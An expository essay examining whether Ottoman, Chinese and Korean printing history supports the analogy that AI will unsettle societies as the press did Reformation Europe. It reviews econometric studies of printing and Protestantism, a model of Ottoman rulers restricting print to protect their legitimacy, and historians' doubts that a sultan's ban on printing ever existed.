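# Ottoman, Chinese and Korean printing as tests of the Reformation analogy for AI

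## The claim that printing caused Europe's upheaval, and how other societies test it

The Reformation analogy is the argument that artificial intelligence will unsettle societies as the printing press is commonly thought to have unsettled Europe after 1517. That October, Martin Luther, a priest in the small German town of Wittenberg, sent his bishop ninety-five theses against the sale of indulgences, by which the Pope remitted the punishment of sin. Printers in Leipzig, Nuremberg, Basel and elsewhere were soon selling the theses. The Pope excommunicated Luther in 1521, and peasants rose across most of Germany between 1524 and 1526. Over the following century, Catholics and Protestants fought wars in France, in the Low Countries and finally throughout the Holy Roman Empire, a loose union of principalities and cities that covered much of central Europe. "Upheaval" here means large-scale religious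 schism, revolt or civil war, not the slower changes in trade, learning and schooling that historians also trace to print.

People who apply the analogy to AI draw different lessons from it. Brookings' *Gutenberg's message to the AI era* (2024), a commentary based on a book by Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the US Federal Communications Commission, warns that new technology "produces upheaval long before it permits stability". It advises governments to supervise the effects of AI, since they cannot call back a technology that anyone may copy. *Elizabeth Eisenstein*, a book the entrepreneur Edo Segal wrote with an AI model, places people today in "the first generation of an equivalent rupture" and looks to the history of print for an idea of what comes next. The media theorist Jeff Jarvis finds reassurance in the same history, and concludes in the World Economic Forum's *The Gutenberg Parenthesis*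 (2024) that people should not fear the latest leap in communications.

Whether the Reformation analogy is a reason for alarm or calm about AI depends on how much of Europe's disorder came from the press itself and how much from the states, churches and markets that adopted it. These causes are hard to separate by studying Europe alone, because it had the press and the institutions at the same time. China, Korea and the Ottoman Empire also knew of printing but, by the usual account, went through nothing comparable, so writers on the subject use them as comparisons.

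### Woodblock printing and movable type

Woodblock printing uses one carved block for each page. A scribe writes the text on thin paper, and a carver pastes the sheet face down on the wood and cuts away everything except the strokes. A printer then inks the raised surface, lays a fresh sheet over it and rubs the back with a brush. The method needs no press, and a publisher who keeps the blocks can print another fifty copies ten years later.

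Movable type divides the page into pieces that each carry one character or letter. A compositor arranges the pieces in a frame, the printer prints every copy of the page, and the pieces are returned to their cases for reuse. Johannes Gutenberg, a goldsmith by training, combined cast metal type with a press in Mainz between 1446 and 1450. Casting the type was the hard part, and the people who could do it kept the method secret. *Information Technology and Economic Change* (Dittmar 2011) dates the earliest known published account of the process to 1540.

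East Asia had printing centuries before Gutenberg. Fourie's *What is an Incunabulum?* dates woodblock printing to seventh-century China and movable type to Bi Sheng, an eleventh-century Chinese craftsman.

| Society | Woodblock printing | Movable type |
|---|---|---|
| China | 7th century | 11th century, in baked clay |
| Korea | 8th century, on the usual dating of a Buddhist scroll found there | Metal type by the 13th century; oldest surviving book printed with it, 1377 |
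| Europe | Early 15th century, mostly pictures and short texts | Mainz, about 1450 |
| Ottoman Empire | No established trade, though Egypt had block-printed amulets before Ottoman rule | Hebrew letters 1493, Armenian 1567, Greek 1627; Arabic-script printing licensed 1727, first book 1729 |

Koreans were printing with metal type at least seventy years before Gutenberg, and no war of religion followed. In the Ottoman Empire, Jewish printers were working in Constantinople within half a century of Gutenberg, but the first licensed press for printing in Arabic script, used for Arabic, Ottoman Turkish and Persian, opened more than two centuries after theirs. Ignorance of the technique plainly doesn't explain the gap, and whether a ban does is disputed.

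### The evidence from European cities

The American historian Elizabeth Eisenstein made the best-known modern case that printing transformed Europe in *The Printing Press as an Agent of Change* (1979). Scribes added errors with each copy, and a text that few people copied could disappear. Print produced many identical copies at once, so scholars in distant towns could compare the same page, send in corrections for the next edition and build on work that was no longer at risk of being lost. Eisenstein regarded this shift as a neglected precondition of the Reformation and of modern science. On religion, she also argued that print raised the standing of the urban middle classes, who had reason to resent an order dominated by the Church and landed interests, and that it let people privately support a cause that had no advocate in their own parish. She called the press "an" agent of change and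 did not think it was the only one.

Her evidence came from texts and careers, and it left a statistical problem open. Towns that attracted printers may have been the sort of towns that would have turned Protestant anyway. Rubin (2012), in *Printing and Protestants*, tried to separate the effect of the press from that prior disposition. His sample is the cities of central and western Europe known to have had inhabitants by 1500. For each, he recorded whether it had a press by that year and whether it was Protestant in 1530, 1560 and 1600. He counted only presses set up before Luther's protest, so the Reformation cannot have brought them there. A third factor, such as literacy before printing, could still distort the result if it drew printers to a town and also made the town more or less open to Luther.

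In a raw comparison, cities with presses were somewhat less likely to become Protestant, which goes against the thesis. But large cities had more presses and also more bishops. Rubin controlled for population, universities, bishoprics, political status, trade links and distance from Wittenberg and Zürich (the home of another reformer, Huldrych Zwingli). With these controls, cities with a press were 9.4 percentage points more likely to be Protestant in 1560 and 11.0 points more likely in 1600. He found no statistically reliable association for 1530, when one would expect pamphlets to have had the most effect.

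To deal with the hidden third factor, Rubin borrowed a device from Dittmar. Printing spread outward from Mainz in rough circles, because the men who knew how to cast type had learned it there or from someone who had. Distance from Mainz therefore helps to predict which towns had a press, and Rubin argues that it had no bearing of its own on a town's religion. The calculation has two steps:

Press = *a* + *b* × (distance to Mainz) + controls + error

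Probability of being Protestant = Φ(*c* + *d* × predicted Press + controls)

The curve Φ converts any number into a probability. Only the part of printing that distance and the controls predict enters the second line, so a town's unrecorded enthusiasm for books should not affect the estimate. By this method, a press raised a town's chance of being Protestant by 52.1 percentage points in 1530, 43.6 in 1560 and 28.7 in 1600. Rubin argues that these figures are higher than the earlier ones because the Church was a major customer of printers, so presses clustered in strongly Catholic towns and the simple comparison hid their effect.

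These estimates are very large, and their direction is easier to believe than their size. Only about a third of German-speaking cities had adopted the Reformation by 1530. When Rubin fitted the two equations jointly by another standard method, the results were weaker, and the effect for 1600 was no longer distinguishable from zero. The published article, Rubin (2014), puts the effect at 29 points or more by 1600.

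Whether a place had a press is also a crude measure of how the press was used. In *Media, Markets and Institutional Change*, Dittmar and Seabold (2015) instead counted the printing firms in each city on the eve of the Reformation. They collected more than 108,000 books and pamphlets printed in German-speaking Europe between 1450 and 1600, and used the wording of the long descriptive titles to classify the religious works as Protestant or Catholic. The sample covers over 190 cities and towns. Of these, 55 had printing before 1517, with a median of two firms. One additional firm was associated with about 20 per cent more Protestant content.

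Lively towns might have attracted both printers and reformers, so Dittmar and Seabold also looked at the deaths of master printers. When a master printer died, arrangements among the local firms to limit competition tended to break down and newcomers moved in, and the date of a death has nothing to do with a town's appetite for Luther. A longer draft, *New Media and Market Structure* (Dittmar and Seabold 2017), describes how they used deaths between 1508 and 1517 in this way, while holding constant the number of firms active in the decade before. As in the simple comparison, they found that more competition led to more Protestant print.

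Dittmar and Seabold propose a commercial mechanism. A city with several printers usually gave its official work to one of them. That printer had good reason not to annoy the council, while the others were freer to sell what the council disliked. Competition among printers also predicted which cities later passed laws reforming the local church, strongly in cities under a feudal lord but only weakly in the self-governing "free cities". They conclude that the spread of the Reformation "was not driven by information technology acting alone". This finding is arguably more useful for the analogy than Rubin's headline figure, because one can look for the same condition, competition among producers, in other places.

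The city studies offer limited evidence about upheaval. They measure a town's religion, printed matter and church laws, but not killing or revolt. They also compare towns within a Europe that already had printing, so they cannot show what would have become of Luther without it. The Reformation influenced printing too, creating the mass market for print while drawing on it. *The Protestant Reformation and Language Choice in the Holy Roman Empire* (Binzel, Link and Ramachandran, 2023) found a sharp rise in German-language religious printing immediately after 1517, in Catholic printing cities as well as Protestant ones.

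Evidence from Germany may not hold for the rest of Europe. Venice was the continent's leading printing centre before 1500, yet Italy stayed Catholic. Cologne, one of the busiest printing cities in the Empire, also stayed Catholic. Rubin's estimates have to exclude Italy and Spain because every town in each region made the same choice, so comparing those towns cannot show why some places became Protestant and others did not. Pettegree and Hall, in *The reformation and the book*, doubt that assumptions drawn from the German book world hold elsewhere. Even for Germany, Davide Cantoni's *Adopting a New Religion* (2011) gives more weight to the calculations of local lords than to access to Protestant preachers or ideas. A prince took less risk in changing religion if a strong neighbour had already done so.

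### A religious war before Gutenberg

Jan Hus, a preacher in Prague, attacked indulgences and the wealth of the clergy a century before Luther. A Church council at Constance condemned him, and he died at the stake in 1415. Four years later his followers threw members of a Prague town council out of the windows of their hall, and Bohemia was at war until 1434. Hussite armies defeated a series of crusades, and a settlement in 1436 allowed Bohemian laypeople to receive the wine as well as the bread at communion, a practice that had become the movement's symbol. Sermons, songs and handwritten tracts had been enough to bring about schism, revolt and civil war, and Gutenberg's press was still about ten years away.

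Defenders of the press can reasonably reply that it explains the Reformation's reach. Fourie lists Hus with John Wyclif and the Waldensians, earlier dissenters whose movements never gained the support that Luther's did, and offers cheap print as the reason for the difference. The Hussites held one kingdom and raided its neighbours, while Protestantism took root from Scotland to Transylvania. On this view, a religious war could happen without print, but perhaps not one across half a continent. But print was not the only thing that had changed by Luther's day. Rubin himself points to research on how the Ottoman armies then threatening central Europe pushed the Pope and the Emperor Charles V into concessions to the reformers. The Ottoman Empire, one of the comparison cases, was therefore also among the causes of the event it is being used to explain.

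### What the three cases can test

The claim that printing caused the Reformation can mean three things. It can mean that printing was sufficient, so that upheaval follows wherever it spreads, though hardly any historian says this outright. Many more have said that printing was necessary, so that the upheaval would not have come without it. *The Revolution Was Printed* (The American Interest, 2017) quotes the historian Carlos Eire as saying "No printing press, no Reformation", and Bill Whitelaw, who applies the history to AI in an online newsletter, reports that most historians regard print as "a necessary condition". Or the claim can mean that printing was a cause only in certain conditions, for instance where rival princes could shelter a heretic or where printers competed for sales. The historian Margaret O'Mara's remark about digital media in Axios' *Gutenberg's legacy and populism* (2019),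 "The technology is an accelerant", is closest to this third reading, because an accelerant does little without something already burning.

Historians most readily defend the claim that printing was necessary for the Reformation, but that claim is the least useful for forecasting. Even if Eire is right that there could have been no Reformation without the press, it doesn't follow that the next great information technology will cause a Reformation of its own, just as a room full of air won't necessarily burn because fire needs oxygen. Anyone using the analogy to forecast upheaval from AI needs to show that printing was sufficient, or else identify the other conditions that were required and give some reason to think they hold today.

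Some comparison cases test these readings better than others. If a society printed widely and had no upheaval, that is evidence against the claim that printing is sufficient to cause one. A society that hardly printed can't show what printing does, and if it stayed calm, that is compatible with all three readings. If it had an upheaval anyway, that is evidence against the claim that printing is necessary, as the Hussite upheaval is.

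Books circulated widely in China for centuries, many of them from commercial publishers, which casts real doubt on the idea that cheap print by itself leads to religious war. But China also had great rebellions in those centuries, some with religious leaders, and the argument holds only if print did not set them off. Costs and readers also differed from Europe's, so a defender of the analogy can still say that Chinese and European printing are not comparable.

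Korea had metal movable type, the technique that Europeans credit with so much, but the court controlled most of its use and editions were small. This is good evidence that the technique alone does not produce upheaval. It is much weaker evidence about the effects of a trade in cheap pamphlets, which Korea did not have.

The Ottoman Empire is the case writers cite most often, but it is the weakest test of what printing does. Until the eighteenth century its Muslim majority had almost no printed books in its own script, so the absence of an Ottoman Reformation cannot show that printing is harmless under strong institutions. The case is instead relevant to the earlier decision to let a technology in. One influential account holds that sultans kept the press out because it threatened the religious authorities on whom their legitimacy depended. If so, the same institutions may have prevented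 both printing and upheaval, and the lack of upheaval would not be evidence of what a press would have done in Constantinople.

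## The argument that Ottoman rulers restricted printing to protect their legitimacy

Three economists, Coşgel, Miceli and Rubin (2012), give the fullest version of this argument in *The political economy of mass printing*. Rubin also studied printing and Protestantism in European cities. The three ask why the Ottoman state adopted firearms quickly but waited almost three centuries to sanction printing in Ottoman Turkish. They argue that a sultan could collect more tax at less cost if his subjects saw him as legitimate, and that the scholars of Islamic law, the ulema, did much to give him that legitimacy. In their account, printing threatened the scholars' hold on learning, so the sultans expected to lose more revenue from it than they would gain. The economists doubt the edicts of 1485 and 1515 that many histories cite as proof of a ban, but they think some severe restriction must have existed.

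### A ruler's choice between growth and legitimacy

The model starts from a ruler who wants as much tax revenue as possible. Revenue depends on how much the population produces and how much of it reaches the treasury:

Revenue = β(θ) × S(θ) = β₀S₀θe^(γθ)

Here θ (theta) is how productively society uses a new technology, ranging from 1 for no use to θ* for the most productive use possible. The taxable surplus is S(θ) = θS₀, where S₀ is the surplus without the technology. The effective tax rate, β(θ), is the share of the surplus that the ruler receives. It builds on a base rate, β₀ = (1 − δ)t, where t is the official tax rate and δ is the fraction lost to corruption and the cost of enforcement. The constant e is about 2.718.

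The remaining symbol, γ (gamma), is the technology's effect on the ruler's legitimacy. If γ is positive, wider use makes subjects more willing to pay. If γ is negative, the ruler receives a smaller share of a larger surplus, and gains only if the surplus grows proportionally more than the share shrinks.

The derivative of revenue with respect to θ is β₀S₀e^(γθ)(1 + γθ). The part before the bracket is always positive, so revenue rises with θ as long as 1 + γθ is above zero. If γ is greater than −1/θ*, revenue rises all the way to θ*, and the ruler allows free use even if this reduces legitimacy somewhat. If γ lies between −1 and −1/θ*, revenue peaks at θ = −1/γ, so the ruler permits uses up to that point and forbids the rest. If γ is below −1, revenue falls from the first use onwards and the ruler suppresses the technology.

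Suppose, for illustration, that printing at its most productive would double the surplus (θ* = 2). Revenue relative to a society without printing is then θe^(γ(θ − 1)).

| Effect on legitimacy (γ) | Ruler's best policy | Revenue under that policy | Revenue with full use |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.3 | Free adoption (θ = 2) | 1.48 | 1.48 |
| −0.8 | Partial restriction (θ = 1.25) | 1.02 | 0.90 |
| −1.2 | Suppression (θ = 1) | 1.00 | 0.60 |

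In the first row, the ruler's share falls by about a quarter, but the surplus doubles, so the treasury collects much more. In the second row, limited printing brings in slightly more revenue than no printing, while unrestricted printing brings in less. In the third row, any printing reduces revenue.

Restrictions also cost money, because a ruler has to have the printers watched or pay them to comply. Coşgel and colleagues write this cost as C(θ) and subtract it from revenue. In the second row, restriction is worth 1.02 and free printing 0.90, so a ruler would restrict printing only if enforcement cost less than about 12 per cent of the original revenue. In the third row, a ban would be worthwhile at any cost up to 40 per cent. Two rulers with equal reason to fear the press might therefore treat it differently if one could enforce restrictions more cheaply.

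### What the ulema did for the sultan

The Ottoman state had absorbed its religious scholars more fully than earlier Islamic states had. The sultan appointed the chief jurisconsult, or *şeyhülislam*, who headed a hierarchy of judges, teachers and legal advisers, and the state supported it financially. Scholars could directly help the state raise revenue. In the sixteenth century Ebu's-su'ud, chief jurisconsult to Süleyman I, gave the opinion that the tithe on crops need not be a tenth and could lawfully be as high as half, depending on what the land would support. Scholars also helped less directly, by delivering the Friday sermon in the sultan's name and teaching that he had a right to rule.

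The scholars' authority rested on teaching in person. A student who wanted to pass on a text read it aloud to his teacher and had to show that he understood it. Most Ottoman subjects were not native Arabic speakers and depended on others to interpret the Qur'an. Coşgel and colleagues argue that cheap printed books would have let people learn by reading, or from any literate neighbour, and so ended the scholars' monopoly on knowledge. In their account, the scholars would then have lost much of their power to persuade people that the sultan deserved their taxes.

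This reasoning would also explain why restrictions depended on the alphabet a text was printed in. A Torah in Hebrew letters did not compete with the ulema, and a forbidden typeface was far easier for an inspector to recognise than a forbidden argument, which kept C(θ) low. The division by alphabet was not strict, since Christians in Aleppo were printing with Arabic type from 1706, two decades before the sultan licensed Muslims to do so.

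### Firearms and European rulers

The Ottomans' adoption of firearms counts against an older explanation for the delay, which is that they were simply conservative or hostile to anything from Christian Europe. They encountered firearms in the 1380s, and the janissaries, the sultan's standing infantry, began using them within a few decades. By the mid-sixteenth century most janissaries carried guns, and the sultans hired foreign experts where they needed them.

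In the model, guns raise both parts of the revenue formula. Conquest enlarged the surplus, and better-armed soldiers, who often collected taxes themselves, made it harder to refuse payment. Almost two-thirds of the men who held tax-collection contracts in 1603–04 came from the military. The contrast between the treatment of guns and printing rules out a general dislike of novelty, but it doesn't single out legitimacy as the reason for the treatment of printing. Any state with armed neighbours needs guns more urgently than it needs books, and a ruler could welcome cannon while objecting to a printed Qur'an on strictly religious grounds.

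Coşgel and colleagues also compare the Ottoman Empire with western Europe, where more than 110 presses were operating by 1480. They argue that European rulers had less to lose because they relied less on the Church than they once had. From the late thirteenth century, kings built up secular power, and writers drew on Aristotle for theories of the state that owed less to the clergy. The popes lived at Avignon between 1309 and 1377, largely under the control of the French crown. Many towns in Italy and the Holy Roman Empire had become self-governing, and the merchants who ran them had little need for a bishop's approval.

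The Church had also lost its hold on book production. Monasteries had once done most of the copying, but by the thirteenth century the new universities were producing religious and secular works on a large scale. Kings and cities supported universities for their own reasons. Florence founded one to draw people back after a plague, and both sides in the Hundred Years' War founded them to encourage patriotism. By the time Gutenberg invented his press, there was already a market for books that the clergy did not control.

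Europe's political divisions also made bans on printing harder to enforce. If one government expelled a printer, another might take him in, so a ban in a single territory would drive away business without keeping out the books. The scribes' guild of Paris delayed printing for about twenty years. The Church burned books and issued an index of forbidden titles in 1559. But no authority could close the trade across the continent, whereas the sultan governed a far larger area under one jurisdiction. This is the easiest difference between the two regions to observe, and it would have made suppression harder in Europe whatever its rulers thought of their priests.

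### Why the policy changed in the 1720s

If legitimacy explains the restriction, the sultan's sources of legitimacy should have changed before he lifted it. Coşgel and colleagues point to two developments. The first is that the ulema became a weaker link between the ruler and ordinary people. During the seventeenth century a few families came to dominate the highest posts. Five families supplied 12 of that century's 42 chief jurisconsults, and 11 families supplied half of the 58 who held the office between 1708 and 1839. Promotion depended more on wealth and connections, and corruption spread. Local scholars grew resentful of their superiors and had less reason to preach loyalty, while their congregations had less reason to listen to them.

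The second development is the rise of provincial notables, the *a'yan*. Their standing came from land, family and local influence, and neither it nor their work in the districts depended on controlling what people read. From the 1680s the sources show a single notable in each district, elected by his peers to represent it. Notables advanced tax money for their districts, maintained public buildings and hunted bandits, and the government increasingly gave them the right to collect taxes, eventually for life.

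In a companion paper, *Political Legitimacy and Technology Adoption* (2011), the three economists include this change in a second model, in which a ruler gets legitimacy from two groups. His decision depends on the technology's combined effect on both groups, each weighted by how much legitimacy it contributes. As he comes to rely more on a group that the technology doesn't harm, the combined harm shrinks towards zero, and at some point he accepts the technology. The economists apply the same reasoning to Russia, arguing that landowning nobles in the bureaucracy held back industrialisation until men with fewer ties to the land replaced them in the decades after the Crimean War.

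The timing of the change fits reasonably well, and so does its cautious form, since the sultan allowed only selected printers to work and excluded religious subjects. In the model's terms, he moved from suppression to partial restriction. But the evidence would also fit other explanations. The authors believe that literacy and towns had probably grown by then, and that better type and cheaper paper had lowered the cost of printing.

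### How well the argument stands up

Nobody has measured γ for any Ottoman sultan. Coşgel and colleagues infer that printing would have damaged legitimacy from the actions of the ulema and the sultans, so their evidence includes the policy they want to explain. If γ can be chosen freely, the model can reproduce any policy. Independent evidence of how much a ruler needed the clergy constrains the model somewhat, and in the Ottoman and European cases this evidence is consistent with the model. But it consists of a few comparisons, chosen by people who already knew the outcomes.

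The argument also doesn't establish that the sultan was right to forbid printing, even if unrestricted printing would have cost him revenue. In the middle row of the table, where γ is −0.8, unrestricted printing loses money, yet the best policy is to permit some of it. A sultan in 1500 could have licensed dictionaries and histories and kept religious books in manuscript, which is roughly what a successor did in the 1720s. Coşgel and colleagues reply that the ulema's standing relied on the oral transmission of every kind of knowledge, so even secular printing would have undermined them. That may be true, but the case for total suppression depends heavily on it, and they offer little direct evidence.

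The argument also requires the sultans to have foreseen that printing would harm their legitimacy. The suggestion is that they had watched events in Europe and feared something similar. But the first Jewish press in Constantinople opened a generation before Luther's protest, so any early decision to keep Muslims from printing too cannot have been a response to the Reformation. The companion paper allows for a ruler who is unsure how much harm a technology will do, but he must still know that the effect is negative, which is easier to believe of a sultan in 1550 than of one in 1490.

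*Reconsidering the Role of Ulema and Scribal Actors in the Ottoman Transition* (Başaran 2023) shows that the ulema were involved in Ottoman Turkish printing from its official beginning. In his 1727 opinion approving the press, the chief jurisconsult assigned three judges to check its books for errors. Two senior judges revived the press after the death of its founder, İbrahim Müteferrika, and a professor from a religious college directed the Imperial Press that opened in 1797. Their involvement suggests that printing was not about to ruin their profession. But all of this happened after the change that Coşgel and colleagues describe, and at first on a press that was not allowed to print works on Islamic law or theology, so it is weak evidence of what the ulema would have thought about printing in 1500.

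Demand for printed books may have mattered more than the model allows. Sabev (2025), in *The Müteferrika Press*, reports that the French scholar Antoine Galland saw a copy of Avicenna's medical *Canon*, printed in Rome in 1593, in an Istanbul bookshop. The bookseller had long been unable to sell it, although he was asking much less than he got for manuscripts of the same work. One slow-selling import proves little about what a local press might have achieved, and Coşgel and colleagues can point to the surge in publishing that looser rules brought in the nineteenth century. New presses published 278 books in the decade after 1831, compared with 33 published in the whole of the eighteenth century. But if readers around 1600 did prefer manuscripts, low demand would have kept printers out even without a ban.

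Sabev's account of Iran raises a similar doubt. Armenians set up a press in Isfahan in 1636, but printing for Muslims in Iran began only in 1817–18. The Ottoman sultans never ruled Iran, so their bargain with the ulema cannot explain the delay there. A defender of the argument could answer that the shahs also relied on religious scholars, in which case Iran would support it, but would have to show that the shahs relied on them as much as the sultans did.

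### Ottoman rule, presses and literacy

It is easier to show that governments affected printing than to show why they did so. *Why did the knowledge transition occur in the West* (Hippe, 2015) compares Europe, Korea and the Ottoman Empire and finds that governments had a major influence on printing in all three. The most substantial statistical work since the 2012 article is *Imperial Rule and Long-Run Development* (Popescu and Popa, 2022), which compares how long each of several hundred European regions had spent under Ottoman rule with the number of printshops there in 1700.

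Regions that spent longer under Ottoman rule had fewer printshops. One estimate implies that a region under the sultans for half of the period up to 1700 had about 70 per cent fewer than a region the empire had never held. In comparisons limited to regions within the same modern country, the gap shrank to roughly half and was only weakly significant.

Popescu and Popa also compared literacy on the two sides of an old border in what is now Romania. It separated Habsburg Transylvania from Wallachia and Moldavia, principalities that depended on the sultan. In 1930, more than fifty years after that dependence had ended, literacy was about 16 percentage points lower on the formerly Ottoman side. Other ways of matching the districts gave gaps of 9 to 21 points. They argue that the late arrival of printing was an important reason for the gap, along with low spending on schools.

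These findings support the view that a shortage of presses did lasting harm. Popescu and Popa do not test whether concern for legitimacy caused the shortage, and they report that historians have reached no consensus on the cause. The regions they study are also poorly suited to testing the legitimacy argument. According to estimates used by Coşgel and colleagues, only about a fifth of Balkan households were Muslim in the 1520s. Most potential readers there used Greek, Cyrillic or other letters that the supposed ban did not cover, and a monk was already printing in Wallachia in 1508. If presses remained scarce among Christians too, the sultan's wish to protect the ulema can hardly be the whole reason.

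Another criticism concerns the source of the ulema's power. Rubin's *Rulers, Religion, and Riches* extended the argument into a general history of why the Middle East fell behind Europe, and gave religious authorities a more active role, in which they used their political position to block the press. Rubin blames their political importance, not Islam itself. Chaney (2017), in a review of the same title, thinks Rubin makes a strong case that powerful clerics did harm, but objects that the argument still rests partly on doctrine, because Rubin holds that Islam was from the start better suited than Christianity to legitimising rulers. Some early Muslim thinkers rejected the union of religious and political leadership. Chaney thinks it plausible that the ulema owed their later influence to historical accident, including a failed attempt by ninth-century caliphs to force them into submission.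 If he is right, the model describes how a sultan might respond to powerful ulema but doesn't explain how they became powerful.

### Printing and the risk of revolt

The 2012 model has no place for upheaval. Subjects in it pay more or less tax, and none of them rebels. An earlier version, *Guns and Books* (2009), did include revolt. There the ruler pays an agent, such as the religious establishment, to support him instead of inciting a rising. If *p* is the chance that a revolt succeeds and α is the fraction of the surplus *S* that would survive the fighting, the agent's price is *p*α*S*. The ruler collects a share β of the surplus and keeps what is left after paying:

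Ruler's payoff = S(β − pα)

Suppose a ruler collects 60 per cent of a surplus of 100, and a revolt would have a 20 per cent chance of success and leave 40 per cent of the surplus intact. The ruler must pay the agent 8 and keeps 52. If printing raises the surplus to 120 but cuts the ruler's share to 50 per cent, he still collects 60. But if printing also doubles the chance of a successful revolt, he must pay the agent 19.2 and keeps only 40.8. He would be better off without the press, purely because it made revolt more promising.

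The three economists assume that printing makes revolt more likely, and they use the Reformation to support that assumption. The sultans' resistance to the press is therefore not independent evidence that printing causes revolt, let alone that it is harmless.

The sultans welcomed firearms for their armies but tried to keep them out of civilian hands. From the late sixteenth century, however, they also recruited large numbers of unemployed young men as musketeers and dismissed them when each campaign ended. Many of these men became bandits or joined the Celali revolts in Anatolia. Coşgel and colleagues judge that the added danger was small compared with the military gains. Even so, firearms did contribute to armed rebellion, so a ruler's willingness to adopt an invention is a poor guide to whether it will cause disorder.

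## The objection that there was no proven ban and that manuscripts also spread disorder

The legitimacy argument assumes that a sultan decided to keep the press from Muslims. General histories often say that Bayezid II forbade printing on pain of death in 1485 and that his son Selim I renewed the order in 1515, but nobody has produced the text of either edict.

### The search for the edicts

Modern writers mention four Ottoman bans on printing. In *Did Ottoman Sultans Ban Print?* (2017), Kathryn Schwartz, a historian of the Middle East, found evidence of only two decrees about printing, and neither was a ban. The article grew out of her search for a ban she had read about as a graduate student. She knew many Ottoman decrees but had never seen that one. Her teacher Blair (2023) retraced the search in a *contribution to the MEBB session in tribute to Kathryn Schwartz*.

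Schwartz then traced the footnotes back to André Thevet, a French priest and traveller, who wrote in 1584 that Bayezid and Selim had threatened death over printed books. He gave no source. Thevet had visited the Ottoman lands but knew no Arabic, and the real writer of his book on the Americas sued him for taking the credit. In the late eighteenth century, an official at the French royal library cited a specific ordinance of 1515, relying on manuscript notes that nobody has since identified. Schwartz suspected that this claim also came from Thevet. Even the date of the first edict is uncertain, since Sabev reports that Thevet put it in 1483.

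In 1911 a contributor to a Turkish historical journal mentioned the edict as a fact. Five years later another replied that the Ottoman archives hold no edicts from before 1553, so his colleague could not have seen it. Coşgel and colleagues report this exchange fairly, and it also weakens the sceptics' case. If no edicts from those decades survive, the absence of this one is weak evidence that no sultan issued it. Schwartz showed that historians have no good reason to believe in the ban, but did not show that Muslims were free to print.

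Some visitors denied that a ban existed. Count Luigi Ferdinando Marsigli, who had lived among the janissaries as a prisoner of war and spoke their language, agreed that the Turks did not print their books but rejected the common belief that a prohibition was the reason. He thought they wanted to protect the livelihoods of their many copyists. Paul Rycaut, an Englishman writing in 1668, however, believed that printing was forbidden because a tyrannical government feared learning.

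The two decrees Schwartz could trace are firmans, orders issued in a sultan's name. In one, from October 1588, Murad III sided with two European merchants after local Muslims seized their printed books in Arabic and Persian. He told his officials to prevent such seizures, which he considered contrary to Islamic law and to his trade agreements. A government that punished printed books with death would hardly have protected the men selling them. But the order concerned imports, so it leaves open whether a Muslim could have set up a press.

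In the firman of 1727, Ahmed III authorised İbrahim Müteferrika and his partner Mehmed Said to print in Constantinople. Ayalon, in *The Arabic Print Revolution*, counts ten benefits of printing in the firman, which also contains the prediction that books "shall become numerous".

In the abstract reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *Did Ottoman Sultans ban print?*, Schwartz also objects to asking why the Ottomans took so long to adopt printing, because the question treats Europe's experience of print as the normal one. She argues that the story of the ban came from European scholars trying to explain what they saw as Ottoman inadequacy. Ottoman reformers later used a history of religious obstruction for their own purposes. The nineteenth-century statesman Ahmed Cevdet stressed that religious books were excluded from Müteferrika's press, and used this to argue that a modern state must limit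 the influence of religion.

### Whether there was a restriction without an edict

Coşgel and colleagues wrote five years before Schwartz, in answer to earlier doubters. They infer a severe restriction without depending on the edicts. The firman of 1727 compares printing to a bride who will be unveiled and not hidden again, which they read as lifting a prohibition. They also find no printed books in Arabic script in the empire before the eighteenth century except those from abroad.

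Neither fact proves that there was a ban. The image of the bride fits a craft that people had neglected as well as one a ruler had forbidden. Müteferrika also reproduced the document in his first book, and Schwartz concluded that he did so to promote his press. A ban would explain the missing books, but so would a general belief that such a press could not make money.

The witnesses Sabev has collected offer better support. Pierre Belon, a French naturalist who stayed in Constantinople in the 1540s, reported that the city's Jewish printers were not allowed to use Arabic type. A Czech traveller, Krystof Haran, later wrote the same and gave the script's sacredness as the reason. In 1634 Jacob Roman, a Jewish book collector, was planning to revive Hebrew printing in the city with a book partly in Arabic. He meant to set the Arabic in Hebrew letters because "the Turks do not want it" in their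 own letters. Roman's evidence is probably the most valuable of the three, since he was arranging a real printing job.

The economists' reply therefore succeeds in part. Some barrier to Arabic type probably existed, at least for Jewish printers, and the exclusion of religious works in the 1720s is documented. But Roman described the wishes of "the Turks" rather than a sultan's order. An unwritten rule sustained by public feeling or by copyists protecting their trade would have had the same effect on printers as a ruler's calculation about taxes. The legitimacy model depends on such a calculation, and there is no record of one for the first two and a half centuries.

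### Presses that worked under the sultans

Hebrew presses operated in Constantinople, Salonica, Edirne, Safed, Damascus, Cairo, Izmir and Tunis in the sixteenth and seventeenth centuries. Abgar of Tokat, an Armenian who had learned printing in Venice, printed six books in Constantinople between 1567 and 1569. Coşgel and colleagues say that the Jewish and Armenian communities had permission to print on condition that they avoided Arabic letters. Sabev knows of no such permission in the archives or the books, and thinks it more likely that they needed none.

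The authorities did intervene when printers took part in quarrels among Christians. The first Greek press in Constantinople opened in 1627 with the support of Patriarch Cyril Loukaris, who was said to favour Calvinist reforms. It was about to print his treatise against the Jesuits when the Jesuits, with help from the French embassy, convinced the court that the press was hostile to Islam. Janissaries destroyed the press in January 1628, after it had printed three books. In 1701 the government closed an Armenian press for spreading Catholic doctrine among Armenians, but left the other Armenian printers alone because their trade was long established. Ottoman officials acted against particular printers and doctrines, much as European governments did.

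A recent discovery complicates the claim that nobody printed in Arabic script before the eighteenth century. *Did the Ottomans Print Arabic-Script Texts Before the 18th Century?* (December 2025) describes receipts block-printed in Arabic script in the 1690s for the poll tax on non-Muslims. The government, which had reformed the tax in 1691, may have ordered the receipts, or forgers may have made them. Jewish or Armenian printers may have done the work, since no Muslim or state press existed.

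If the receipts were official, the government did not object to printing in Arabic letters as such, and was already using print to help collect revenue. If they were forged, they show only that someone in the city had the skill to print them and was willing to break the law. Either way, they are tax forms, and a state could welcome printed forms while opposing printed books.

### Weak demand, costly type and a working manuscript trade

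Müteferrika's press is the closest thing to a test of what Ottoman readers would buy. It issued sixteen titles between 1729 and 1742, mainly on history, geography and language. According to a note added after 1759 to the letters of César de Saussure, a Swiss nobleman who had known Müteferrika, the printer left piles of unsold books, and his disappointed heirs gave up the business. The inventory of his estate, which Sabev found in 2002, lists the unsold copies of each title. Many of the books were by then about ten years old and still unbound.

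The stock suggests slow sales, but it is a poor measure of overall demand for print. Müteferrika could not sell religious works, which were the mainstay of the Hebrew, Armenian and Greek presses, and the government fixed the prices of some of the books he did sell.

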